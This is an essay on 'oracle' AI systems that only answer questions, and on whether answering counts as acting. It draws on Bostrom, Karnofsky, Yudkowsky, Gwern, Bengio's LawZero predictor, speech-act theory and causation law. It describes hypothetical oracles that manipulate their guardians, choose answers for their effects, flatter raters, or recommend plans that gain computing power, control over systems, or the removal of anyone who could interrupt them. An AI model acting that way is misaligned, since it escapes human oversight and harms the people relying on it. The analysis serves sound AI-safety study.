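# When answering a question becomes taking an action: AI systems that only answer questions

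## Question-answering AI and the claim that it does not act

An AI oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to the questions it receives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the early debate. Most writers on oracles have in mind a machine far more capable than any human, and they propose it as a safer alternative to one that sends emails, trades shares or controls robots. The idea also covers simpler systems. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats the software that mathematicians use to compute integrals as a primitive oracle for a single domain.

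The case for oracles is that they only tell people things, whereas other machines take actions that may be harmful. Whether that difference can support a safety argument depends on what counts as an action and on what happens to an answer after the oracle gives it.

### Oracles, agents and what surrounds them

Writers usually contrast the oracle with the agent, but they draw the line in different places. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) draws it by what the system can operate. Besides answering questions, an agent might send emails or control actuators, the motors and switches through which a computer moves things. A voice assistant that could phone the hospital on request would already be an agent in this sense. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an agent by how it selects its outputs,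 counting a system as an agent if it chooses them for the results they will bring about.

This definition is more useful because, unlike the other one, it leaves open the possibility that a system with only text output could still be an agent, if it chose the text for its effects. Bostrom allowed for this in his book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle might not be agent-like at all, or it might be a rational agent that can act only by answering.

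A recipient is the person or program that receives an answer and may carry it out. A scaffold is ordinary software that determines what a model is given as input and what happens to its outputs. In a chat window the scaffold does little more than display text, while in a coding assistant it runs the model's text as commands, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step.

Bostrom distinguished oracles from genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which act autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added "tool AI" in a 2012 critique, reproduced in a forum post as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and displays the result. An agent would make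 the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the driver the best one.

Some AI systems are both tools and oracles, but a system can be one without being the other. Karnofsky took the oracles in the existing literature to be machines with goals, either confined to a box or carefully built to "wish" to be helpful, whereas a tool has no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, doubted that intelligence and goals could be separated so easily. A tool also need not answer questions. Grace imagines one that continually reads scientific papers and produces popular science books without anyone asking it anything.

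### The safety claim at its strongest

A defender of oracles would want four conditions to hold together: no hands, no network access, no standing goals, and a human who decides.

The system controls no robot, bank account or valve, so it can affect the world only through somebody else. Sarma and Hay report that some researchers saw this as a way around the immediate need to solve the value alignment problem, which is how to give a machine goals that match human values. An oracle might then help those researchers design safe agents later. Grace's summary of Bostrom adds another argument, that anyone who means to confine a genie tightly might do better to withhold its access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

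Cutting the network connection removes indirect ways of acting on the world, such as hiring people online or copying the program to another computer. Byrnes combined both conditions into a rule that advanced AI may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". Such a rule is attractive because outside auditors would have some chance of checking it, whereas a rule about how much impact an agent may have would be vaguer and much harder to enforce. However, Byrnes assumed that somebody had already built an oracle that gives honest and non-manipulative answers, and a later note on the post describes it as old and not representative of Byrnes's current thinking.

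Under the condition about goals, the system has no goal that carries over between questions and that an answer could serve, so it may be wrong but has no reason to mislead. Karnofsky made this point about the map software, which might misread a request and rank a poor route first, but has no quantity to increase by tricking the driver. The driver can also look at the route and take another road.

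These conditions depend on one another. If the system has no goals, a human reviewer only has to catch mistakes. If it does have goals, the reviewer also has to catch deception, perhaps by a system much cleverer than the reviewer. Some conditions are also easier to check than others. An inspector can confirm that a computer has no network cable, but it is much harder to find out whether training has given the system goals. Inspecting the machine can't show whether the human really makes the decisions, because that depends on how people in the workplace use it.

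### Answers as the actions open to an oracle

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Under this definition, answering is a way of acting, and an oracle differs from other machines because it has no other way to act.

An oracle must have an output channel to be useful, and that channel could carry a range of answers to any question. Somebody will read the answer and think or do something slightly different as a result, so each possible answer leads to a somewhat different future. Decision theorists call such a range of options a set of available actions. Removing the oracle's motors and network connection reduces the number of available actions but cannot eliminate them all.

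An oracle that may say only yes or no has two options per question. Over twenty questions it has about a million possible sequences of answers, and a single page of free text allows vastly more. Two of the control methods in Sarma and Hay's survey limit these options. One restricts the oracle to yes or no, and the other resets it after every question so that it cannot spread a plan over many answers. Both make the oracle less useful, since a manager with a complicated problem may want more than a single yes or no.

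*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), restates the point in current vocabulary, describing a question-answering oracle in a persistent world as an agent whose actions consist of text. The word "persistent" is important because, if the effects of one answer carry over into the next question, the oracle is in the same kind of loop with its surroundings as a robot, only slower.

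Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom most feared that an oracle would use this channel for social engineering, or talking people into things. In a passage quoted by Sarma and Hay, they describe an oracle that offers its users an end to war and disease, tailors its arguments to each listener, and exploits rivalries within the institution that is supposed to guard it. According to LessWrong's account of their paper, they still thought an oracle was probably safer than an unconfined AI.

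The observation establishes that answers are the actions available to an oracle, but not that any particular oracle selects among them by their effects. The social-engineering story needs that further step, because a manipulator must have a goal. A thermometer has no goal, yet people open windows because of what it shows. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that restricting a machine to a screen marks no real boundary, because the machine still alters the voltages in its own circuits and the nerve impulses of whoever is reading. This is physically correct, but a printed bus timetable also alters its readers' nerve impulses, and it needs no safety argument. Showing that answers have effects is therefore not enough to show that an oracle is dangerous. That an oracle chooses its answers for their effects is a further, substantive claim about how its developers built and trained it. Genewein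 and colleagues' wording does not distinguish between these claims, at least if "agent" means a system that chooses outputs for their results.

### Models that answer and act

In 2012 this debate concerned machines that did not exist. By 2026 most deployed language models both answered questions and took actions. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, write that models now call tools, move money, delete records and send messages on a user's behalf. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers connect a language model to a computing device through software called a harness, or scaffold. The same model can sit behind a chat window in one product and behind a scaffold that executes its output in another, so whether it is an oracle may depend on the software around it.

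Li and Zhao think the change of surroundings also changes where the harm lies. A chatbot's harm is in the text it produces, so a developer can train the model to refuse to produce harmful text. When a model acts, the harm depends on whether the user granted the authority that the action uses, which the text the model sees does not show. For example, a command to delete a record looks the same whether or not the person who asked for it had the right to delete it.

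The drift towards action has an economic cause that people in the oracle debate anticipated. Byrnes was replying to a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern, which argued that companies would have an incentive to build agents even if they had a safe oracle, because agents get more done and work faster. Grace had similarly argued that oversight can be prohibitively slow, because a machine that waits for consent needs a person there to give it.

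LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is working on a predictor that only answers questions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the organization in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components.

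The predictor's first intended use, however, is as a guardrail for other companies' models. It will estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the surrounding system will block the action if the estimate is too high. A program will receive this estimate and act on it immediately. Bengio and colleagues account for the old observation in their design by including the release of an answer among the actions whose harm the guardrail must estimate.

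### A hospital manager asks a question

Suppose that the manager of a hospital asks an oracle how to cut waiting times in the emergency department. The oracle might return any of four things, all of them text on the same screen:

- (a) A statistic. Patients who arrive on Monday evenings wait 190 minutes on average, against 110 minutes in the rest of the week.
- (b) A forecast. If the department changes nothing, the average wait will pass four hours by the end of January.
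- (c) A forty-step plan. An early step moves two nurses from mornings to evenings, a later one ends the contract with an agency that supplies temporary doctors, and the last changes how the wards report free beds.
- (d) A script. When somebody runs this short program, it logs into the staffing system and rewrites the rota, the schedule of who works when, for the next eight weeks.

None of these answers moves a nurse by itself, but they differ in how much the manager has to add. The statistic leaves the whole decision to the manager, who must work out why Monday evenings are slow and what, if anything, to do about it. The forecast makes the problem somewhat more urgent but doesn't offer a remedy. The manager can strike out any step of the plan, but may not see that step 9 is harmless only if step 31 also goes ahead. With the script, the manager only has to press a key to approve it, and a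 manager who cannot read code would do so without knowing what the script does.

The hospital could remove the keystroke as well, by installing a scaffold that runs whatever script the model returns. The model and its output would be exactly the same, but most people would say that the hospital now had a machine that rewrites rotas.

One also cannot assume that people read the simpler answers carefully. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on systems whose answers people take as fact, lists settings where a reader may act on an answer without checking it, including clinical and ward-level summaries and AI agents that read a figure and then act on it. It adds that the same failure is worse in an action, since a correct figure can at least contradict a wrong one later. For example, if an error in a rota leaves too few doctors working one evening, correcting the rota afterwards does not undo the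 shortage.

Answers like these can affect the world in three ways. The most obvious is that a recipient carries them out. When staff work through the plan or a computer runs the script, the oracle brings about actions that it cannot perform itself.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If the local newspaper prints the forecast of a four-hour wait, people with minor complaints may stay away, and the wait never reaches four hours. Or tired nurses may read it and resign, and the wait reaches five. In both cases the forecast affects the wait even though it contains no instructions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this among the basic difficulties with oracles, whose advice can change the outcomes it is meant to inform.

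The remaining route is the spread of an ability. A manager who has worked through the forty steps can repeat them next year without the oracle and teach them to another hospital. The ability can also reach people who mean harm. A table of the hours when the wards are short of staff would help a thief learn when nobody is watching the drug cupboard, as well as helping a manager. Bostrom noted, in Grace's summary, that people might misuse an oracle even when it works as intended. Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse outside the scope of their safety argument, which concerns only the goals the predictor itself might have acquired.

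## When words count as acts: four tests

An answer can change what happens in a hospital, but that does not settle whether giving it was an action. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have used at least four tests to distinguish informing from acting, usually for different purposes. Which of the hospital's answers count as actions (the statistic, the forecast, the forty-step plan or the script) depends on the test.

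### The channel test

People often defend oracles by saying that they only output text. This defence relies on a test under which an output is an action only if it affects the world by some means other than conveying information. By that test, a machine acts when it lifts a patient but not when it displays the patient's weight. Byrnes's rule about pixels on a screen was a version of this test.

Under the channel test, the statistic, the forecast and the plan are information. The script is also information while it is only displayed, but it becomes an action once a scaffold runs it.

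The test has trouble with messages that plainly do things. In *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) give a software assistant booking a hotel room and one buying 100 shares as examples of physical actions. Software does both by sending messages, which is also how it reports that the share price is falling. If the purchase is an action and the report is not, the difference cannot be in how they are transmitted.

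Serafini and colleagues also count the report as an action, which they call an "informative action". In their scheme, a program that sorts documents acts only when it communicates the result, because the person who asked then knows something new. This avoids the problem, but it makes almost every answer an action. They limit the category to effects that are directly relevant to people, and concede that relevance is hard to define formally.

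### The convention test

A more natural explanation of the share purchase is that the message was an order, and an order changes what the broker has to do. Under the convention test, an utterance is an act if saying it changes someone's rights, duties or status. The idea comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures were published in 1962 as *How To Do Things with Words*. Austin was arguing against philosophers who assumed that a statement only describes a fact, truly or falsely.

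Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker may perform with one sentence. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as informing, warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as persuading or misleading the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference between meaning and illocutionary force with the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat.

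Whether "Two nurses will move from mornings to evenings" on the hospital's screen is an instruction depends on things outside the sentence, above all on authority. Someone who announces a name for a ship without the authority to name it has not named it, and Austin called such a failure a misfire. Other acts, such as bets, need a response from the listener. Insincerity is a different kind of fault, because a promise the speaker does not intend to keep is still a promise, although a defective one.

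Austin's categories are too broad to separate an oracle from an agent, because informing and advising are illocutionary acts too. In *Speech, Crime, and the Uses of Language*, the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt (1989) used the narrower category of "situation-altering" utterances to work out what a principle of free speech need not protect. Volokh (2004), in *Speech as Conduct*, explains that these utterances change rights or obligations by being made, not by revealing a fact. They include orders, promises, agreements and offers. Schwarzschild (1990), reviewing Greenawalt's book, gives the examples of a card player's "I bid three hearts" and a robber's "Your money or your life". By contrast, when a doctor tells a man he has an infectious disease, the man's new duties towards other people come from the disease, not from the doctor's statement.

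The statistic and the forecast are therefore not acts on this test, and neither is the plan as long as it is advice. If the hospital told its staff to treat the oracle's plans as instructions from management, the same plan would become an order. The script doesn't oblige anybody to do anything until it is run. Running it changes the nurses' duties, at least in a hospital where the rota is binding.

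Volokh objects that many ordinary opinions also change obligations just by being voiced. A person who says that all soldiers in a war are murderers comes to feel a duty not to fight in it, and a scientist who publishes a serious criticism puts its target under some obligation to reply. Schwarzschild observes that "Your wife has a lover" may alter a situation as much as a promise does. Greenawalt conceded that the boundary would often be fuzzy.

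For a safety argument, the convention test's omissions are a bigger problem than its vagueness. Volokh notes that, on Greenawalt's account, an explanation of how to commit a crime is merely an assertion of fact. The table of hours when nobody watches the drug cupboard would be one too, so under the convention test alone, both would belong in the same category as the bus timetable.

### Whether language models assert, advise or order

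The convention test seems to require a speaker, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be one. Most of the dispute concerns assertion, the act of presenting something as true. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that general discussions tend either to deny that models perform speech acts or to argue that they may be capable only of assertions.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the case that chatbots make assertions. People use chatbots largely because their outputs are informative often enough, and on many accounts an assertion is an utterance that aims at truth. Chatbots also appear to switch between speech acts. Users object when a chatbot presents an invention as fact, but not when it writes false sentences in a story they asked for. That difference is hard to describe without saying that the chatbot asserted something only in the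 first case. Advanced chatbots also usually defend a claim when challenged, and retract it if the user shows that it is unsupported.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that fine-tuning may give a model the function of describing things correctly, but they argue that to make assertions, a speaker must also be open to sanction by the people it talks to. Williams and Bayne quote their example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. People can keep track of its reliability, and it responds to their complaints, but losing credibility is not bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think much the same is true of current chatbots, because there is little reason to believe that they are conscious or care about anything.

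Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the listener, and so must at least partly understand what beliefs are. Tiehen holds that this means understanding what beliefs cause, and that standard language models cannot learn about causes from the statistical patterns in their training data. For example, in church records from Murcia in Spain, the probability of rain on a given day between 1600 and 1836 was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. That figure alone doesn't show whether prayer brings rain or whether droughts lead both to prayer and, eventually, to rain.

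The weakest step is the claim about learning causes, which Tiehen takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and admits is controversial. It is particularly hard to apply to a coding assistant trained partly by running commands and observing the results, because running a command is the kind of intervention Pearl says a learner needs.

*The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* goes further, denying that a language model's text has any meaning. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models are not cooperative partners in conversation, because cooperative speakers owe one another respect and nobody owes it to a model.

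Williams and Bayne take a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what they did today is doing something close to asserting, without yet having all the abilities of an adult speaker. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too, with a different mixture of abilities. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. By altering those patterns, the researchers could make the models treat false statements as true. This suggests that the models have something like beliefs that affect what they write, although it doesn't show that the models intend to inform anyone.

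This graded view seems more plausible than either extreme, but it leaves the question of responsibility open. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, either chatbots do not really speak, or people need a notion of responsibility broad enough to apply to a chatbot.

Orders depend much less on the machine's mind. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes. The driver presumably has to pay whether or not the system understands what a fine is, because the authority belongs to the department. Designers can decide in advance what kind of act a message between programs counts as. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) describes languages for software agents in which each message is explicitly labelled with its illocutionary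 force.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's three acts to a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and treats the sentence as a claim to knowledge that the model lacks. Even if the model has not asserted anything, its answer can still have an effect, because the user may turn up at three.

### The selection test

The convention test was not enough for dangerous information, so Greenawalt also relied heavily on the speaker's purpose. Schwarzschild reports that Greenawalt would punish someone for publishing a recipe for a hydrogen bomb only if they intended a crime to follow. Greenawalt would also exempt someone who is asked for advice and disinterestedly recommends a crime. Schwarzschild complains that Greenawalt never explained why the value of sincere advice should outweigh its harm.

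Under the selection test, an output is an action if it was selected because of its effects. This makes purpose the only criterion, but in a sense that does not require a mind. Bengio and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this idea and use it to distinguish predicting an agent from being one. A predictor may describe how a burglar would enter the pharmacy or how a negotiator would bluff, or even forecast what people will do after reading its answer. None of this makes it an agent, provided it would give the same answer regardless of the consequences of giving it.

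Bengio and colleagues propose building such a predictor with consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers. Training uses a fixed set of data. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by checking which one's forecasts turned out better after release, because real-world effects would then influence the selection. Bengio and colleagues also plan to relabel most of the text the model learns from, so that a threat in the data appears as a record that a certain person made a threat. The model should then learn to explain the threat and be less likely to imitate it. They specify what this relabelling must achieve but do not supply a finished method.

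Reading the four hospital answers doesn't help in applying this test, because it depends on why the oracle chose each answer. Suppose the oracle forecasts a four-hour wait. Giving that forecast was an action if the oracle chose four hours over three and a half because the larger number would persuade the manager to hire more staff, but not if four hours was its best estimate. The manager sees the same answer either way. The statistic could be equally suspect if the oracle picked it from a hundred true statistics because of the conclusion the manager would draw.

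Evidence that a system is aiming at an outcome has to come from how the developers trained it, or from many of its answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest that aiming shows up statistically when a system reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A hospital can learn very little from one forecast that is half an hour too high, but a thousand errors across different departments that all favour hiring would be hard to explain without some kind of selection.

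Anyone applying the test must also specify which effects and which part of the system they mean. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. Bengio and colleagues point out that this rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. A flattering answer is then an action in the sense that training favoured it for pleasing raters, but this doesn't show that the model is trying to rewrite the rota.

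Even the design by Bengio and colleagues involves some selection by effects, because its guardrail filters answers by their predicted consequences before they reach the user. They place this filter in the scaffold, where auditors can read the criteria. The complete system might therefore count as an agent while the predictor does not. An answer can also cause harm without being selected for its effects, and their safety argument sets aside honest mistakes. Training that rewards only accuracy can also favour steering, if a forecast can alter the outcome it predicts.

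### The intervening-choice test

Lawyers have long faced a version of this problem, because almost any act contributes to countless later events. In Honoré's example, from the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child born as a result grows up to commit a murder. Nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

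The intervening-choice test borrows a principle from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law*. As quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), the principle is that the "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention of a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation that the first created, and the two must not be acting together. Under the test, an answer stays mere information if somebody else's free and informed decision comes between it and the outcome.

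Honoré defended the principle partly by appealing to people's sense of who they are. If a student's exam success belonged equally to every parent, teacher and doctor whose help it required, it would no longer be especially the student's. Some evidence also suggests that the principle matches ordinary judgment. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice is empirically well founded.

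The exceptions are cases where the recipient's choice was defective. Honoré observes that people naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another person causes what that person does, but would not normally say this of an adviser. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* adds that a later actor breaks the causal chain only if they are a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young, insane or very drunk.

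Under that entry, the later actor must also have a motive that the earlier one did not supply, and must be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm rather than through carelessness. A thief who uses the table of understaffed hours meets both conditions. A manager who follows a bad plan because the oracle recommended it, and is careless at worst, probably meets neither. This is awkward for defenders of oracles, because malicious users break the legal chain of causation most clearly, while the safety claim for oracles depends mainly on well-meaning users.

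After receiving the statistic or the forecast, the hospital manager usually still has a real decision to make. A manager who approves the plan without understanding how its steps depend on one another, or runs the script without being able to read it, has not made an informed decision. If a scaffold runs the script automatically, no human decides anything after the system answers.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the courts' decisions fit the formula badly. It cites an English case in which the judges treated a drug addict's decision to inject himself as voluntary and informed. In another case, a man drank whisky from a supposed friend who hoped it would kill him. The man knew what he was drinking, but the appeal court accepted that his decision might not have been informed, because he did not know what the friend intended. If that is right, a manager could check all forty steps of a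 plan and still not make an informed choice if the oracle had selected the plan for some purpose of its own. The intervening-choice test would then partly depend on the selection test.

### A true answer that somebody follows blindly

Suppose the manager asks which shift could lose two nurses with the least effect on average waiting times. The oracle, which has no goals, correctly answers that it is Saturday night. The manager has come to trust the oracle and removes two nurses from that shift without asking anyone who works it. Fewer patients come in on Saturday nights, but more of them have serious injuries, and one dies because no nurse is free.

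The oracle did not act under the channel test, because it only displayed a sentence. It did not act under the convention test either, because it gave no order and the manager was free to ignore the answer. Nor did it act under the selection test, because neither the death nor the manager's reaction played any part in producing the answer. But it did act under the intervening-choice test, because the manager chose freely without knowing the one thing that mattered, so that choice does not separate the answer from the death.

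We should not conclude that the oracle is to blame. Honoré notes that modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. The intervening-choice test is still the most useful of the four for deciding blame, because it makes us consider what the manager knew and whether the hospital or the developer encouraged such trust. The convention test matters to blame when somebody has lent the oracle their authority. If the hospital had ordered its managers to follow the oracle, much of the responsibility would move from the manager to the hospital.

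The selection test is the one to use for predicting what the oracle will do next. An oracle without an aim may give another unhelpfully narrow answer tomorrow, but its answers should not keep pushing the hospital towards empty Saturday night shifts. If the oracle chose this answer in order to weaken the Saturday shift, the hospital should expect more true answers chosen to have the same effect. The answer's wording, its truth and the manager's response could be identical in both cases.

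Someone who wants to prevent another death needs to know what could stop a bad answer from harming a patient. The channel test helps to find the places where software carries out an answer with no person involved, but it doesn't cover answers that people read and act on. For those, the hospital has to ask whether the recipient knows enough to refuse a bad answer and is likely to do so. This is the intervening-choice test without the question of fault. A rule that the senior nurse on a shift must agree to any cut in its staff would probably have saved this patient, whether or not the oracle had an aim.

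## Step-by-step plans that others carry out

A senior nurse who can veto staff cuts has a fairly easy job when the oracle's answer is one sentence about Saturday night. The job is much harder when the answer is the forty-step plan, partly because of how a system produces a plan.

### How a plan differs from a fact

The hospital's records contain the waiting times for Monday evenings, so an oracle only has to find them and take an average. The plan isn't in any record, so a system has to consider things the hospital could do, predict what would follow, and keep the combination with the best predicted result. Computer scientists call this a search. If each of the forty steps had three options, there would be about 12 billion billion possible plans. No machine compares them all, so the result depends partly on which plans the system considered.

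A plan need not be an action under the selection test. The system selects the plan for what would happen if the hospital carried it out, while the test concerns the effects of giving the answer, which also depend on whether the manager believes it. A system could find and display the plan with the shortest predicted waits whether or not anyone was likely to follow it. The two kinds of effect are the same only when the recipient reliably carries out whatever the system displays.

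A plan also fixes many choices at once. If each step of a forty-step plan has a 1% chance of containing a fault that the reviewer overlooks, the whole plan has about a one in three chance of containing at least one. That figure counts only faults within single steps. Forty steps also form 780 pairs, and two steps that are sensible on their own can be harmful together, as when one moves nurses off a shift and another ends the contract that would have covered their absence.

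Finally, people can follow a plan without understanding it. A manager who doesn't understand a statistic can do very little with it, but anyone can follow a list of instructions. This is much of what makes plans useful, but it also means that staff on the wards may carry out a plan that nobody has thought about.

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's case for tools depended on people inspecting plans before using them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described a tool and an agent as two-instruction programs that make the same calculation, after which the tool reports the result and the agent executes it. The tool's report would include the recommended action's probable intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. Programmers who can separate the two instructions can leave out the execution, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software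 allowed this. For example, Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead display its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

The institute Karnofsky criticized hoped to build a machine that would act on its own, with goals that its designers had shown in advance to be good for humanity. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. With a tool, people could see what a goal would lead to before connecting it to anything able to act.

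Some of Karnofsky's critics objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work with the data it had and recommend gathering more. People might later drop particular review steps and let it gather some kinds of data without asking, once it was clear that gathering those kinds worked as intended.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky turned the idea into a procedure. A program would compute a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. It would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the goal and run the program again until the policy looked safe and desirable, then implement it by other means. After enough successes, Karnofsky added, "more automation may be called for".

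### Yudkowsky's reply

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) left open whether such a system might be the best design, but denied that it would avoid the hard problems of building a safe machine. Two of these problems concern the search and the person who reads its result.

Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that scores every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner doesn't work that way. It takes shortcuts, and some of the faster ones may produce a route slightly worse than the best. With a broad question, such as how to cure a disease, much more depends on the shortcuts. The user specifies only the goal, but the answer also depends on which plans the search can easily generate.

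In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom later described how a sufficiently capable search might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt the software. In his story the software carries out the plan itself. A person who read the plan in those words would presumably reject it, but might accept a milder version. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post from 2014, points out that the best plan makes the best use of the resources its owner controls, including the AI. Step 12 of the hospital's plan might therefore be to give the oracle control of the rota. The oracle could recommend this without wanting control, because it might be the quickest way to shorten the waits.

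Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the chess computer, to illustrate reasons that humans can't read. If it recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planning oracle might likewise offer the DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human could confirm by reasoning that the protein would fold as described.

If developers require a plan that people can understand, the system has to predict what its reader will believe after each possible explanation and choose between explanations on that basis. It is then selecting its output for an effect on a person. Yudkowsky argued that every obvious way of scoring the explanations goes wrong. If developers reward good outcomes, a false explanation that gets the reader to do the right thing will score well. If they reward explanations that turn out accurate, an explanation can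 score well by helping to make itself true.

Karnofsky hoped to avoid this by having a fixed routine print the policy, with no goal governing what it displayed. Yudkowsky replied that the routine would still have to leave things out, because a list of every effect would never end. Suppose a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. The summary will mention the music only if something in the system marks music as valuable to people. Choosing which effects to report therefore requires a good understanding of what people care about, and giving a machine that understanding was a large part of the problem the tool was supposed to avoid.

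Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had dealt with such problems many times. Nobody could make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, yet the map shows a driver where the route goes and roughly why. Yudkowsky offered an example less favorable to Karnofsky's argument, the winning entry in a million-dollar contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to say why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that the people who built it had good ways of finding out, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had asked them.

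I think Yudkowsky was right about the summary, but the examples of unreadable plans prove less than they seem to, because people can check a plan without understanding why it works. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, mathematicians and programmers needed thirty years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube and that some positions need that many, but anyone can check a particular solution by turning the cube. A laboratory could make the cancer protein and test it before any patient received it. Plans are harder to check when their results come late, or when they cannot be tried without carrying them out for real. Even a good test measures only what the testers thought to measure, so it would miss an effect like the lost music.

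Karnofsky's argument is therefore most convincing for something like the map, where the goal is narrow and a driver who dislikes the route can leave it. Yudkowsky also admitted he had made little progress in saying precisely what we gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

### Whether users keep the human step

Karnofsky's procedure requires a person to look at the plan. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that users would remove this person because people are slow. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. A competitor that skips the approval has no such limit. Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern in everyday software, such as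 car software that adjusts the fuel mix without the driver's approval.

The people who remain may also contribute less and less. Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects the same to happen with any tool that people come to trust, because they check it less.

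Gwern even doubted that Google Maps was a good example of a tool. So many drivers follow its routes that they change the traffic, and Google doubtless tests different versions and keeps the ones that people use more. The map and its drivers might therefore form an agent with a goal that nobody wrote down. This is a guess about how Google works, but there is better evidence about YouTube. In a 2019 talk that Gwern cites, an engineer described how YouTube had replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The new system brought the largest improvement of any launch in two years, and the engineer said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still chose what to watch, but the recommendations now counted as actions under the selection test.

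Gwern's second argument was that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to study and which experiments to run learns faster. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If so, an oracle's developers could end up with an agent without choosing to build one.

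Byrnes replied in 2019 that commercial pressure was no reason to give up on oracles. People could use a weak oracle to help design a stronger one or a safe agent. More importantly, Byrnes argued, every safe design will have a more powerful, less safe alternative that somebody is tempted to build, so at some point society has to agree not to build it. Society might as well stop at oracles, which could already provide much of the benefit. If it instead settled on carefully restrained agents, a rogue employee might remove the restraints with a small change to the program. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work.

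Byrnes had low confidence in all this and acknowledged that the technical barrier might not exist. With current language models the barrier is very low, because connecting a model to tools is routine work for a programmer. One commenter objected that people could technically remain in the loop without making much difference. This is a serious gap in the rule about pixels on a screen, because an auditor who verifies that a machine only displays things on a screen still can't verify that the person reading it ever refuses anything.

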